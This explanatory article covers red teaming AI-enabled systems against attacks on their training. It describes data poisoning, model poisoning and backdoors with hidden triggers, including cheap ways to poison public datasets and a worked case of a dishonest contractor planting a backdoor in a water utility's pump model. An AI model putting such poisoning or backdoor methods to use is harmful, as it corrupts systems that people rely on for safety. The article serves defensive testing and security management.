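# Red teaming a whole AI-enabled system against attacks on its training

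## AI-enabled systems, attacks on training and security management: the basics

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it, within agreed limits, so that it can fix the weaknesses the group finds. Armies and security agencies used red teams long before AI companies adopted the term in the early 2020s, mostly for people who try to get a finished chatbot to give bad answers. A smaller group of testers examines what an attacker could do while a model is still being trained, and how the damage would affect the product that the model controls.

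The target is an AI-enabled system, a product or service in which one or more AI models work together with data pipelines, software, hardware and people. In a bank's fraud detection system, for example, a model scores each payment, other software blocks suspicious ones, a database supplies the customer's history, and an analyst handles the complaint when a score is wrong. Someone who wants a fraudulent payment to go through can start by targeting any of these.

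### How a model reaches a product

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour is determined by a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these weights automatically by showing the model examples and adjusting them until the model's outputs fit. An attacker who can manipulate the data can therefore also manipulate the logic of the system, as the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies note in joint guidance on AI data (NSA, 2025).

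The invented bank from earlier builds its model in ordinary steps. Its engineers collect past payments, and analysts label each one honest or fraudulent. The engineers write training code, much of it on top of free software libraries. To save effort, they download a base model, which someone else has trained on a broad range of data, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the bank's own payments. The result goes into a model store, a repository from which other software fetches the approved version. Once deployed, that version runs on live payments. Staff monitor its mistakes, and the engineers retrain it every month on recent data.

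That last step creates a loop. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes an AI system as a training environment and an operation environment, with data from operation flowing back into training. Anyone with an ordinary bank account can therefore contribute examples to next month's model.

The table shows an opening for an attacker at each step. Most entries follow *Development-time threats*, a public catalogue from OWASP, a non-profit security community.

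| Step | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Plant false records at a supplier, on web pages that a dataset points to, or in transit |
| Labelling | Swap labels, as an insider or through a labelling contractor |
| Training code | Alter a library, a setting or the training script |
| Base model | Publish a tampered model for others to download |
| Fine-tuning | Slip bad examples or false human ratings into a smaller dataset |
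| Model store | Replace the approved weights |
| Deployment | Change the configuration, or send crafted inputs to the finished model |
| Monitoring | Tamper with the checks or with the data they rely on |
| Retraining | Use the product in ways that feed false examples into the next round |

Some of these openings cost little to exploit. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, some of them on domains that have expired. Whoever buys such a domain decides what the next downloader receives. NSA and its partners estimate that gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively would cost roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M. Wikipedia is vulnerable because it publishes snapshots at known times twice a month, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, leaving editors too little time to correct them. The agencies cite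 an analysis in which attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. These figures describe control over raw data. Whether a product trained on that data misbehaves depends on what its builders download, filter and train on, which is one reason to test the whole chain.

The training environment is also unusual to defend because, as OWASP points out, its developers handle sensitive data. Software developers usually work with made-up test data and keep sensitive records in the live system, but model builders need the real records. The tools that run in the training environment, such as a data-cleaning library, can often access both the training set and the weights.

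### Poisoned data, poisoned models and backdoors

An AI-specific attack exploits how a model learns or responds. A training-phase attack is one that takes place while engineers train, fine-tune or retrain the model.

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the model learns. In OWASP's example, an attacker breaks into the training database of a camera system for an autonomous missile and adds pictures of houses labeled "fighter plane". The missile then attacks houses. This attack is crude, and testing would probably reveal the error before launch, since any decent test set contains houses.

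In a refined version, the attacker teaches the model to misclassify only houses with a white cross on the door. No test set contains such houses, so the model passes, and the attacker paints the crosses later. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The model learns it in training and shows it only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Triggers don't have to look odd. Kiribuchi and colleagues list a white square in the corner of an image, but also changes too faint to see and combinations of everyday things. In one of their examples, a model reports a car whenever a bird and a human appear together.

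Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the input that triggers it is rare in the test data. Suppose somebody has taught the bank's model to pass any payment of one exact amount, and the bank tests the model on 100,000 payments. Two are for that amount, both are fraudulent, and the model passes both. Measured accuracy falls by 0.002 percentage points, which nobody will notice. The bank needs to know the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack produces the effect the attacker wanted, which here is 100%. Measuring it requires running trials with the trigger, which a defender normally does not know but a red team that planted the backdoor does.

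Inspecting the model directly is also hard, because it has no readable code for the hidden rule and people can make little sense of its weights. Defenders can search the training data for statistical outliers or for examples that produce unusual activity inside the network. OWASP recommends such checks but warns that a careful attacker will make the poisoned examples resemble the rest.

Model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained model, or another learned component, that engineers then build into the system. Say the bank downloads a base model for reading the text that accompanies payments, and an attacker has altered it so that one company name always looks harmless. The flaw may well survive when the bank fine-tunes the model, even if all the bank's own records are clean. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows only whether the file matches what the source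 released, so it will not detect changes made before publication. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's cyber security centre and agencies from seven other countries issued in March 2026, makes this point about datasets.

Data poisoning and model poisoning each have a narrower and a wider sense. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) ties data poisoning to control over part of the training data. OWASP and a draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also count poisoned documents that a model looks up while answering. The narrower sense is more useful for attacks on training, because a retrieved document can spoil an answer without changing the model's weights. For model poisoning, Kiribuchi and colleagues use a wider sense that includes tampering with the training program, for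 instance changing its settings so that the model memorises its data and later leaks it. A report that a team "tested for poisoning" is therefore unclear unless the team specifies what it altered.

### Attacks on a finished model

Other AI-specific attacks happen after training. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes the model to make a mistake. Kiribuchi and colleagues recount the classic demonstration, in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and the model classified it as a gibbon. Prompt injection works on models that take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker types a hostile instruction directly or hides it in a web page or document that the model will later read for someone else.

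Neither needs access to the training process or changes the model. A poisoner has to act earlier, but every copy of the weights then carries the flaw. A backdoor requires someone to plant it during training and someone to present the trigger afterwards.

Attacks on a model's training and attacks on its inputs after deployment can look the same from the outside. NIST mentions altered stop signs that models misread as speed limits, with nothing wrong in the training data. OWASP describes an attacker who puts slightly altered stop signs into a self-driving car's training set with the label "35 miles an hour". In both cases the car drives past a marked stop sign, so engineers cannot tell which problem they have from an exercise that looks only at the car's behaviour. If the training data was poisoned, they can look for the bad records, remove them and retrain, and they also have an intruder or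 a dishonest supplier to find. If it wasn't, there are no bad records to remove, and they have no reason to expect that retraining on the same data will help.

### Why the line between AI-specific and conventional attacks is hard to hold

Conventional attacks exploit ordinary flaws in software, networks or human habits, for example through a stolen password, an unpatched server or a malicious attachment. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC defines conventional cybersecurity as cybersecurity that is not AI-specific, and leaves it to other standards. NIST likewise leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to older taxonomies, and Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that protection against unauthorised network access is already in place. This division is sensible for organising the literature, but it describes actual attacks poorly.

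Suppose an attacker tricks one of the bank's engineers into giving up a password, then uses it to open the table of labelled payments and change a few hundred labels. The monthly retraining picks up the changes, the new model passes its tests, the model store lists it as approved, and the payment system fetches it. Stealing the password is a conventional attack, and the data poisoning starts when the attacker changes the labels. Ordinary defences could stop the attack before the model is retrained. A second factor at log-in could keep the attacker out, an alert could flag edits made at three in the morning, and a signature check could halt training when the data no longer matches the signed copy.

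A network tester would probably report access to a database and stop. A machine learning specialist would start from an already poisoned dataset and report that the model learned the wrong thing. Even if both reports were accurate, the bank would still not know whether its own controls would stop an attack somewhere between the database and the trained model.

An AI model can also be used to carry out an ordinary computer break-in. Some common model file formats can contain executable code, which runs when somebody loads the file. Kiribuchi and colleagues name Python's pickle format and note that this is an intended feature that attackers misuse. The model's answers may still be good, so a team that studies only those answers can miss the attack.

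In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers go for the weakest link, whichever discipline it belongs to. They want specialists in AI attacks and conventional red teams to merge. Their evidence includes a comparison of 99 published papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported preparatory agreements with the system's owner, scanning, or the exploitation of ordinary software flaws. Publications are an imperfect guide to practice, since companies keep many exercises private, but secrecy alone is unlikely to explain so complete a gap.

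An opposing camp wants separate channels for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate rewards for finding them. It fears that security habits from ordinary software will impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that a realistic attacker has to think about the whole system, and that components which are each secure can still fail in combination. They are plainly right about the stolen password and the changed labels. The opposing camp has a better case on repairs. According to the same paper, many AI weaknesses have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes a software bug, so a joint team will still need different advice for the two.

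### Red-team exercises, penetration tests and chatbot prompting

People use "red teaming" and "penetration testing" loosely, but the two exercises can find different things. NIST's security glossary defines *penetration testing* as testing in which assessors try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. It defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. For the bank, a penetration test might establish whether an outsider can reach the training database. A red team would take a goal such as "get a fraudulent payment approved" and use any route allowed by its rules of engagement, the written limits of the exercise, which might not involve the database at all. If the defenders, or blue team, are not warned, the exercise also shows whether they notice the attack.

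Prompting a chatbot for bad answers is a narrow form of red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defines AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, such as harmful or discriminatory outputs. Much of the prompting is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which one model writes attacks, the target model answers, and a third model judges the answers. This setup can try far more prompts than people could. But it has only a customer's access to the system, so it gives no information about who can edit the training data, and it will find a backdoor only if one of the prompts happens to contain the trigger.

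*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) distinguishes "micro-level" red teaming, which covers the model alone, from "macro-level" red teaming, which covers a system from the first idea to its retirement. It also traces the history of red teaming from the early nineteenth century, when the Prussian army played a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and government agencies used red teams more widely after the attacks of September 2001, partly to challenge comfortable assumptions. In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

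### What a security management system does

A red team's findings are the weaknesses that the exercise has shown, each reported with its evidence, its effect and the conditions under which it appears. Somebody then has to take responsibility for each finding, pay for the repair and check that the repair works. Many organisations already have a system for this, the information security management system (ISMS), usually modelled on the standard ISO/IEC 27001. An ISMS consists largely of responsibilities, written rules and regular meetings. The vehicle industry's counterpart is the cybersecurity management system (CSMS), an audited requirement under UN Regulation 155.

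Security management is a cycle that begins with identifying risks, when staff list what the organisation needs to protect and what could happen to it. They tend to leave AI off this list. ISO/IEC 27001 does not explicitly cover the development environment, according to OWASP, but the management system can handle it once someone adds training and test data, model parameters and technical documentation to the list of assets. If the bank lists its customer database but not its table of fraud labels, nobody will rate the risk to the labels.

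The next step is to rate the risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. For poisoning, the likelihood is mostly guesswork. An exercise is worthwhile here because it can replace a guess with an observation of how much access and how many records were enough for the attack, and whether the alarm went off.

To treat a risk, the bank might restrict who can edit labels, keep a signed copy of each dataset, or require a person to approve large payments whatever the model's score. Requiring approval would limit losses, though the model would still be poisoned. Sinha and colleagues recommend layering measures like these around weaknesses that nobody can patch. For a model already poisoned, OWASP describes further training on clean data, and pruning, which removes parts of the network that the main task does not need. One such method reportedly needs clean data amounting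 to only 0.1% of the original training set. It is also quoted as being about thirty times faster than training from scratch, but that figure comes from MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, and may not hold for a large modern model.

Testing, which includes red-team exercises and narrower tests, checks whether the treatment works. Monitoring means watching the live system for odd behaviour and new threats. In an audit, someone independent compares the organisation's practices with its documented commitments. The cycle then starts again with the list of assets. It has to repeat more often for AI than for most software, because retraining can change a model's behaviour without any change to the code. NSA and its partners therefore want verification every time new data or user feedback enters the model.

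Organisations can drop a finding at any stage of this cycle. Majumdar and colleagues ask them to track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it and verify that the fix has not caused new problems. They write that red teaming becomes "a performative exercise" without this process.

Red-team exercises that attack training differ so much in size and setting that their headline results are hard to compare. Comparison is easier when the reader knows what was in scope, who did the work and where the findings went. The scope might be a model on a researcher's machine or the route from a data source to a working product. The people doing the work might or might not know both machine learning and ordinary intrusion. The findings might go into a published paper or to someone with the duty and the budget to act on them.

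## Planning and running an exercise across the whole system

Before anyone plans an attack, the system's owner has to write down which outcome is unacceptable. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, call this an operational objective and want it to be specific enough to test, so they consider "The system should be safe" too vague. For an assistant that sorts security alerts, they suggest the objective that it must never downgrade or close a serious incident unless a human analyst confirms the decision.

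As a running example, an invented water utility has sensors on its 400 pumps that record vibration, temperature and motor current. A model uses these recordings to predict which bearings will fail within two weeks (predictive maintenance). If the model predicts a failure, the maintenance software orders a repair. If it rates the pump healthy, a planner may postpone the next inspection. Engineers retrain the model every month on new recordings, some of which come from an outside repair contractor who also labels the condition of each bearing. The utility's objective is to ensure that no failing pump misses an inspection because someone tampered with the model's training.

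### System boundary, assets and attack paths

The red team starts by deciding what the system under test includes. It should include both the training environment and the operation environment that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe. It should also include the contractor's upload account, where an attack could begin, and the planner's decision, through which the attack would take effect. OWASP recommends keeping development data in separate areas with their own access rights, for instance for outside data, data preparation and training. If the utility has such areas, the team marks every point where recordings pass from one to the next, because a control there could stop a bad recording.

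The team then lists the assets: recordings, labels, weights, the training script, and the alarm limits in the maintenance software. The test set needs its own entry, because anyone who can edit it can hide the effects of poisoned data from the engineers. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to estimate, before the attack begins, how valuable each AI asset is to the organisation and how likely an attacker is to exploit it.

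The team finds attack paths by working backwards from the unacceptable outcome. A failing pump misses its inspection only if the planner postpones it. The planner will do that if the model rates the pump healthy and the separate fixed-limit vibration alarm stays silent. A model with a backdoor will rate a failing pump healthy if someone supplies the trigger. To create the backdoor, an attacker has to get poisoned recordings into the training set, and the contractor can upload recordings. Other paths lead to the same outcome. For example, someone who can replace the weights in the model store doesn't need to poison any data.

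Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against ending the path at the model's output. A later control may catch a bad prediction, and a small error may become serious once other software ranks or combines the model's outputs. The beginning of the path matters just as much. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors in the most advanced models, divide a typical attack into two phases. The attacker first gets into the infrastructure, through a network intrusion, stolen credentials or inside access, and then manipulates the training process. Someone who poisons public data can skip the first phase, and so can a dishonest contractor to whom the utility has already given an account.

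### The attacker's access, knowledge and budget

A team with full control over training can teach a model almost anything, so a successful poisoning test means little until the team specifies which attacker it is simulating. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider altering the weights a valid attack if the assumed attacker has broken into the model repository, but not if the attacker is an ordinary outside user.

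The utility decides to test against a dishonest employee of the contractor. This person has one upload account and permission to start and stop pumps during repairs. The person knows the file format and roughly what kind of model the utility uses, but not the rules of the filter that screens new recordings. The attack must fit within the year left on the contract and use no paid help. The trigger is three restarts within a minute, which leave a recognisable pattern in the motor current. The employee uploads recordings of worn bearings that contain this pattern and labels them healthy. The team also has to limit how many recordings it may poison, since experiments on language models have shown that a small number can be enough.

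Banerjee and Aarne use a three-level scale for stronger attackers. Those at the lowest level, including skilled criminal groups, have about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. At the middle level, many foreign intelligence agencies could assign about a hundred people for a year, with up to $10 million. At the highest level, the most capable states could spend close to $1 billion and employ a thousand people over several years. The utility's contractor falls below the lowest level, and the report should note this so that nobody later takes a good result as evidence of protection against a state.

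Banerjee and Aarne also suggest running several rounds to find the minimum defence the blue team needs to detect and block the attack. The red team starts with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and loses these advantages in later rounds. At the utility, the red team could first write directly to the training store knowing the filter's rules, then use only the contractor's account, and finally work without knowing the rules. If the attack fails even in the easiest round, the utility can probably skip the others.

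The choice of tools also limits what an exercise can find. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares this with a bank that hires people to test its building's security. Lockpicks help them test the doors, but carrying lockpicks looks suspicious if they are trying to talk their way past employees. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the bank gets a false sense of security. The same could easily happen with poisoning. OWASP's *AI security testing* reviews open-source tools for attacking predictive models. Its tables list two, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Armory, as covering model poisoning during development. Foolbox and DeepSec cover only deceptive inputs to a finished model, so a team that picks either for convenience leaves attacks on training out of its exercise.

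### Rules of engagement

According to Sinha and colleagues, the owner and the red team should draw up the rules together. The owner defines the scope, the attackers of interest and the evidence it wants, and gives legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The red team contributes its experience and stays within the limits. The two sides also agree on who will tell other affected parties about a weakness, and when. A poisoning exercise needs extra rules because the damage can outlast it. If testers forget to remove a batch of poisoned recordings, it can end up in every future version of the model.

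The red team should therefore train on a copy of the pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne recommend isolated computers, a replica of the training process and representative versions of the model, because an attack on a real training run could do irreversible damage and waste millions of dollars of computing. They admit that this is less realistic and are not confident that a replica is realistic enough. A copy has no staff who might notice a strange upload. The utility can test whether staff notice by uploading harmless recordings with correct labels but odd features to the live system, which engineers then remove before the next training run.

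Each poisoned recording must be traceable, so the red team enters its checksum, pump number and time in a list that a referee keeps. The checksum alone isn't enough, because it changes when the data-cleaning software cuts or rescales the recording. The red team also has to keep any identifying mark out of the recording itself, because the filter might catch the mark instead of the poison.

The team quarantines models it trains on poisoned data in a separate store that the live maintenance software cannot read. After the exercise, someone outside the red team deletes these models, their backups and any models derived from them, and searches the real training store for entries on the referee's list. OWASP advises developers to record a checksum of the approved weights and compare it before each deployment. Here the same check confirms that no poisoned model has replaced the live one.

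The rules also need to cover who may stop the exercise and for what reasons. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a tester in China said that managers had ordered the team to stop attacking a generative model. "They want the blue team to win", the tester explained. The utility could allow a halt if people or the water supply are in danger, and require anyone who stops the exercise for another reason to give that reason in the report.

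Rules like these suit fine-tuning and monthly retraining, where one run is cheap. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to run an exercise at all for pre-training, the long first stage of training a large model. Later training may erase the poisoned behaviour, so a test that stops after pre-training doesn't show whether the attack would work. If the behaviour survives in a real model and is hard to remove, the developer may have to restart training at ruinous cost.

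### Running the attack

The team first checks that the utility's controls work under normal conditions. OWASP asks for this in its advice on AI agents, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a control failed because of the attack or never worked. For example, a tester might upload a recording with an impossible temperature and see whether the filter rejects it.

The red team then has to deliver the attack by the same route a real attacker would use. For systems that look up documents, OWASP tells testers to put a hostile document through the real intake process instead of pasting its text into the model's prompt. They should confirm that the system retrieves the document before testing how the model reacts, so that they can tell a failure of intake from a failure of the model. Poisoned recordings should also go through the real intake process, because the red team learns nothing about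 the contractor's account or the filter if it copies them straight into the training set.

Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data can produce models that respond differently to a trigger, so the team should retrain several times and record the settings of each run. It should also log every action and its time, so that it can later work out when the blue team could have noticed something and when it did.

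OWASP lists model poisoning among the threats to test for, but it assigns detecting permanent changes from poisoning to ordinary performance validation, which compares the model's answers with a test set. This validation can miss a backdoor because a test set rarely contains the backdoor's trigger. An exercise on training attacks therefore needs separate trials that include the trigger.

### The model test and the system test

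The utility's red team now has a backdoored model in quarantine. The team adds the restart pattern to 60 recordings of failing bearings and runs the model on them. The model rates 54 of them healthy, so the attack success rate is 90%.

Sixty trials leave some uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express it for a proportion, has the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

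where p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 80% to 95%. It covers the luck of which recordings the team happened to pick. It doesn't cover differences between training runs, and it would be too narrow if all 60 recordings came from the same few pumps.

Models make mistakes without any attacker, so the team also gives the same 60 triggered recordings to a clean model. The clean model misses three failing bearings, so the poison accounts for nearly all of the poisoned model's 54 misses. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an error as a penetration only if an attacker could feasibly cause it and it defeats the objective. The model test is incomplete by that standard, because no pump has missed an inspection yet.

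For the system test, the team divides the attack into five stages and estimates the chance that the attack passes each one, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings enter the training store | 0.8 | 80% |
| They survive the filter, and the retrained model passes its checks | 0.5 | 40% |
| The model rates a failing pump with the trigger healthy | 0.9 | 36% |
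| The fixed vibration alarm stays silent | 0.7 | 25% |
| The planner postpones the inspection | 0.6 | 15% |

The product, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, is about 0.15, so a single attempt by this attacker has roughly a 15% chance of making a failing pump miss its inspection. The 0.9 comes from the model test and assumes that the restart pattern reaches the model as clearly from a real sensor as from a prepared file.

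Multiplying the chances is correct even if the stages affect one another, as long as each chance is conditional on the attack having succeeded at the earlier stages. For example, a badly worn bearing may both set off the vibration alarm and be harder for the model to misjudge. The team therefore has to test the alarm on the bearings that fooled the model, because a random selection of failing bearings could give a misleading figure.

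The 15% is also less certain than it looks. If the 0.5 comes from five of ten poisoned batches surviving, its 95% interval is about 24% to 76%. The final result could then be anywhere from about 7% to 23%, even if the other estimates were exact. Running the whole attack from start to finish would avoid the need to multiply, but three successes in 20 complete runs would leave an interval of about 5% to 36%, and every run requires another training run. A sensible compromise is to measure the stages separately and add a few complete runs in case the stages interact unexpectedly.

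An attacker who fails can try again next month. If ten attempts are independent and each has the same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.151)¹⁰, or about 81%. But independence is doubtful, because every attempt meets the same filter and probably the same planner. If the filter either always or never recognises this kind of poison, and the 0.5 only expresses the team's uncertainty about which, the probability falls to about 49%, because in half of the possible cases every attempt fails. Defenders may also react to failed attempts. If half of those failures lead the utility to close the contractor's account for good, the chance of eventual success is about 26%, even with no limit on the number of attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure has a higher chance.

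The utility can use these figures for different decisions. The 90% shows that the backdoor works reliably once it is in the model, so the utility should not count on the trigger failing, but it doesn't measure how hard the backdoor is to plant. The 15% is the chance of success for one attempt, and the table behind it helps the utility decide where to spend money. If a better filter let through 10% of poisoned batches instead of 50%, the 15% would drop to 3%. A fivefold improvement at any other stage would have the same effect, so the utility can choose the cheapest improvement. The 81% is a warning that a low chance per attempt offers little protection when attempts take little effort, but it is a poor forecast. None of the figures includes the probability that a contractor would attempt this, which belongs in the risk rating that follows the report.

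### Reporting and retesting

A finding should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for the attacker's assumed capabilities, the behaviour the attack caused, the objective it violated, the number of trials, the success rate and the exact configuration. OWASP also asks for rates instead of a single pass or fail, and warns against dismissing a rare result if its effect would be severe. At the utility, a useful finding would go beyond stating that the model is vulnerable to poisoning and identify the contractor's account, the recordings that survived the filter, the model version, and the share of planners who postponed an inspection on the model's advice.

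The report should also list what nobody tested. OWASP treats such gaps as findings in its guidance on agents and document retrieval. If the red team never tried to replace the weights in the model store, the report should state this so that the utility does not assume the store passed the test.

The last of OWASP's eight general steps is to retest the system after the repair. The red team should repeat the old attack and also try a different restart pattern, because engineers may have written a rule against the original one. Even if the improved filter stops all 30 poisoned batches in a test, the Wilson interval still allows a true rate of up to about 11% for poisoned batches getting through. The team also has to test the filter on honest recordings, because a filter that rejects everything unusual would stop the attack but might also discard the rare failures the model most needs to learn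 from.

### Who runs the exercise

A central internal team, the product team, a supplier or outside testers can run the exercise. These groups differ in what they know, how free they are to report bad news and whether they can access the training data. The table describes typical cases, which a contract or a good manager can change.

| Team | Skills | Independence | Access to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
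| Central internal team | Attack methods, and experience from other products | Medium: outside the product's chain of command, but with the same employer | Usually possible with permission |
| Product team | Detailed knowledge of the pipeline, often little experience of intrusion | Low: it judges its own work | Full |
| Supplier | Detailed knowledge of its own model or component | Low: a bad result could cost it sales | Full for its own data, often none for the customer's |
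| Outside testers | Whatever the client pays for | High, although the client sets the scope | Often none |

Testers with ready access to a system tend to be less independent of it. At the utility, the engineers who retrain the model could start a poisoning exercise right away, but they would be looking for flaws in a filter they wrote. A central team like Microsoft's avoids some of this conflict of interest, but it may need weeks to understand how pump recordings become training examples.

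The case for using outside testers comes mostly from ordinary security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, notes that outside penetration testers can find critical flaws that even highly qualified internal teams miss, but stresses that their work builds on internal security work and cannot replace it. Whether this advantage extends to poisoning depends on what the outsiders are allowed to access. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US government-backed exercise during the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, in which selected testers attacked office software with built-in generative models. They worked through a dedicated testing interface and tried to produce outputs in six categories of risk. This arrangement suits a search for bad outputs, but it would give testers no opportunity to alter training data.

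Some commercial services promise more. IBM's *Evolving red teaming for AI environments* advertises a team with skills in data science, AI red teaming and application testing. It lists data poisoning among the attacks the team simulates and pipeline security among the team's four areas of work. Because this is a vendor's description of its own service, it shows that the service is available but not how often clients give the team access to their training data.

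Experts disagree about whether one team should do everything. OWASP wants teams that test agents to have both machine-learning and intrusion skills, and Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge. Banerjee and Aarne think too few people have deep expertise in both. They propose that US intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' training infrastructure, while separate security firms try to poison models from various assumed levels of access. Their plan is easier to staff, but it risks leaving untested whether intruders could use the access they gained to poison a model. The organiser could reduce that risk by giving the machine-learning team exactly the access that the intruders obtained.

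### What AI red teams actually test

Recent research suggests that practitioners concentrate heavily on the outputs of finished models. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming of generative AI. Most of those who described their work tested text models, mainly for harmful content such as misinformation and bias. Testing often took place after the product was finished and just before release, too late to influence its design. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. One participant did mention "data contamination" as a strategy.

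Ren and colleagues also found it hard to distinguish the separate teams that textbooks describe. Some engineers doubled as red teamers, and some participants attacked a system and then worked out the fixes themselves. This saves time, but it means the same person decides how hard to attack and how much repair work will follow.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts and conversations meant to provoke harmful answers from language models. The researchers conclude that how practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. Such a dataset is useful for comparing chatbots, but a team that starts from one has already decided to attack through the prompt.

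*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, examined documents instead of people. It covered 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Instructions ranged from a general request to make the AI behave badly to a named risk with a list of subcategories.

The researchers then tested how much the instructions matter. They took five real sets of instructions and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very general and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they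 explicitly defined it. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions limits which risks an exercise can find, and that its results can't be interpreted without knowing the instructions. Their experiment concerns prompts, so the particular effects may not carry over to poisoning, but the general lesson very likely does. For example, if a utility asks its red team to "test the AI model", the report will probably cover the model but not the contractor's account.

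These studies cannot show how rare training-phase exercises are, because their samples favour people and papers concerned with prompts. Feffer and colleagues left out red teaming in conventional cybersecurity and methods that had no instructions to analyse. Ren and colleagues excluded two people who tested AI in automated textile manufacturing, because their work concerned defective textiles rather than harm to users. Those two were probably the closest in the sample to the water utility's red team, but Ren and colleagues report nothing more about them.

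### The dispute over what red teaming is

Majumdar and colleagues see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, and argue that it has become too narrow. Their macro-level red teaming follows a system through seven stages. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it looks for ways that parts of the system could fail together. At the data stage, it examines how the organisation collects, stores and controls data, and considers deliberate poisoning. During development, it examines the training process and the risk of tampered software from suppliers. At deployment, it checks how new versions reach users and whether the organisation can return to an old one. During maintenance, it looks at monitoring and how the organisation decides when to retrain. At retirement, it considers leftover data and the move to a successor. Micro-level red teaming of the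 model takes place alongside this work, and results from each level should change the priorities of the other.

For the utility, this would mean running part of the exercise at the design stage, before the model exists. The red team could ask why the contractor both repairs the bearings and labels them. If the utility then gave the labelling to its own staff, the attack would become harder, and the red team would not have needed to poison any recordings.

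Sinha and colleagues treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, by which they mean imitating a realistic adversary. They argue that cyber red teaming expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and can expand to cover AI too. It would bring established rules of engagement, methods for modelling attackers, disclosure procedures and mature tools. They describe existing tools for AI red teaming as mostly research code that few people maintain. They also recommend that testers deal with easy weaknesses before complicated ones, as real attackers do.

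Both camps want to test whole systems and differ mainly on whether a finding requires an adversary. For example, the pump model might miss failures on one make of pump because the training data contained few examples of that make. Majumdar and colleagues would expect a red team to report this. Under the definition of Allahbakhsh and colleagues, it is an ordinary model error, and a team that imitates the dishonest contractor might never find it. The utility would want to know in either case, because a missed failure does the same damage whether or not an attacker caused the miss.

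However, a remit this wide, with seven stages of questions, can produce a long list of worries with no evidence about which ones an attacker could exploit. For attacks on training, the cyber approach has the advantage that the team can count how often an attack reaches the pump. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge problems with their own approach, including a lack of suitable tools and the difficulty of coordinating so many people. They also doubt that cybersecurity methods will transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically, which is a fair objection to Sinha and colleagues too. A practical division would be to ask the broad questions at inception and design, when changes are easy to make, and to imitate an attacker once there is a pipeline to attack.

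### The charge of "security theater"

The 2024 paper "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", by Michael Feffer and four co-authors, surveyed the practice and found that it lacked structure and common standards. Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper offered a list of questions for organisers to answer and document. Majumdar and colleagues, summarising such criticism, mention the lack of agreement on scope, structure and criteria for success, and the worry that some exercises are mostly for show.

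One reply, from Sinha and colleagues, is to borrow discipline from cybersecurity. Three of them, including Feffer, also wrote the 2024 paper. They want the owner and the red team to hold each other to account, with a defined attacker, agreed limits and a duty to report and repair flaws. In 2026, Feffer and colleagues also called for organisers to publish their instructions as part of the method.

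More structure could also make an exercise superficial, because a team could complete every item on a form without attacking anything difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes from penetration testing that creativity and realism matter more than fixed checklists. Organisers can have both structure and creativity if they standardise the plan and the report but let the testers choose how to attack.

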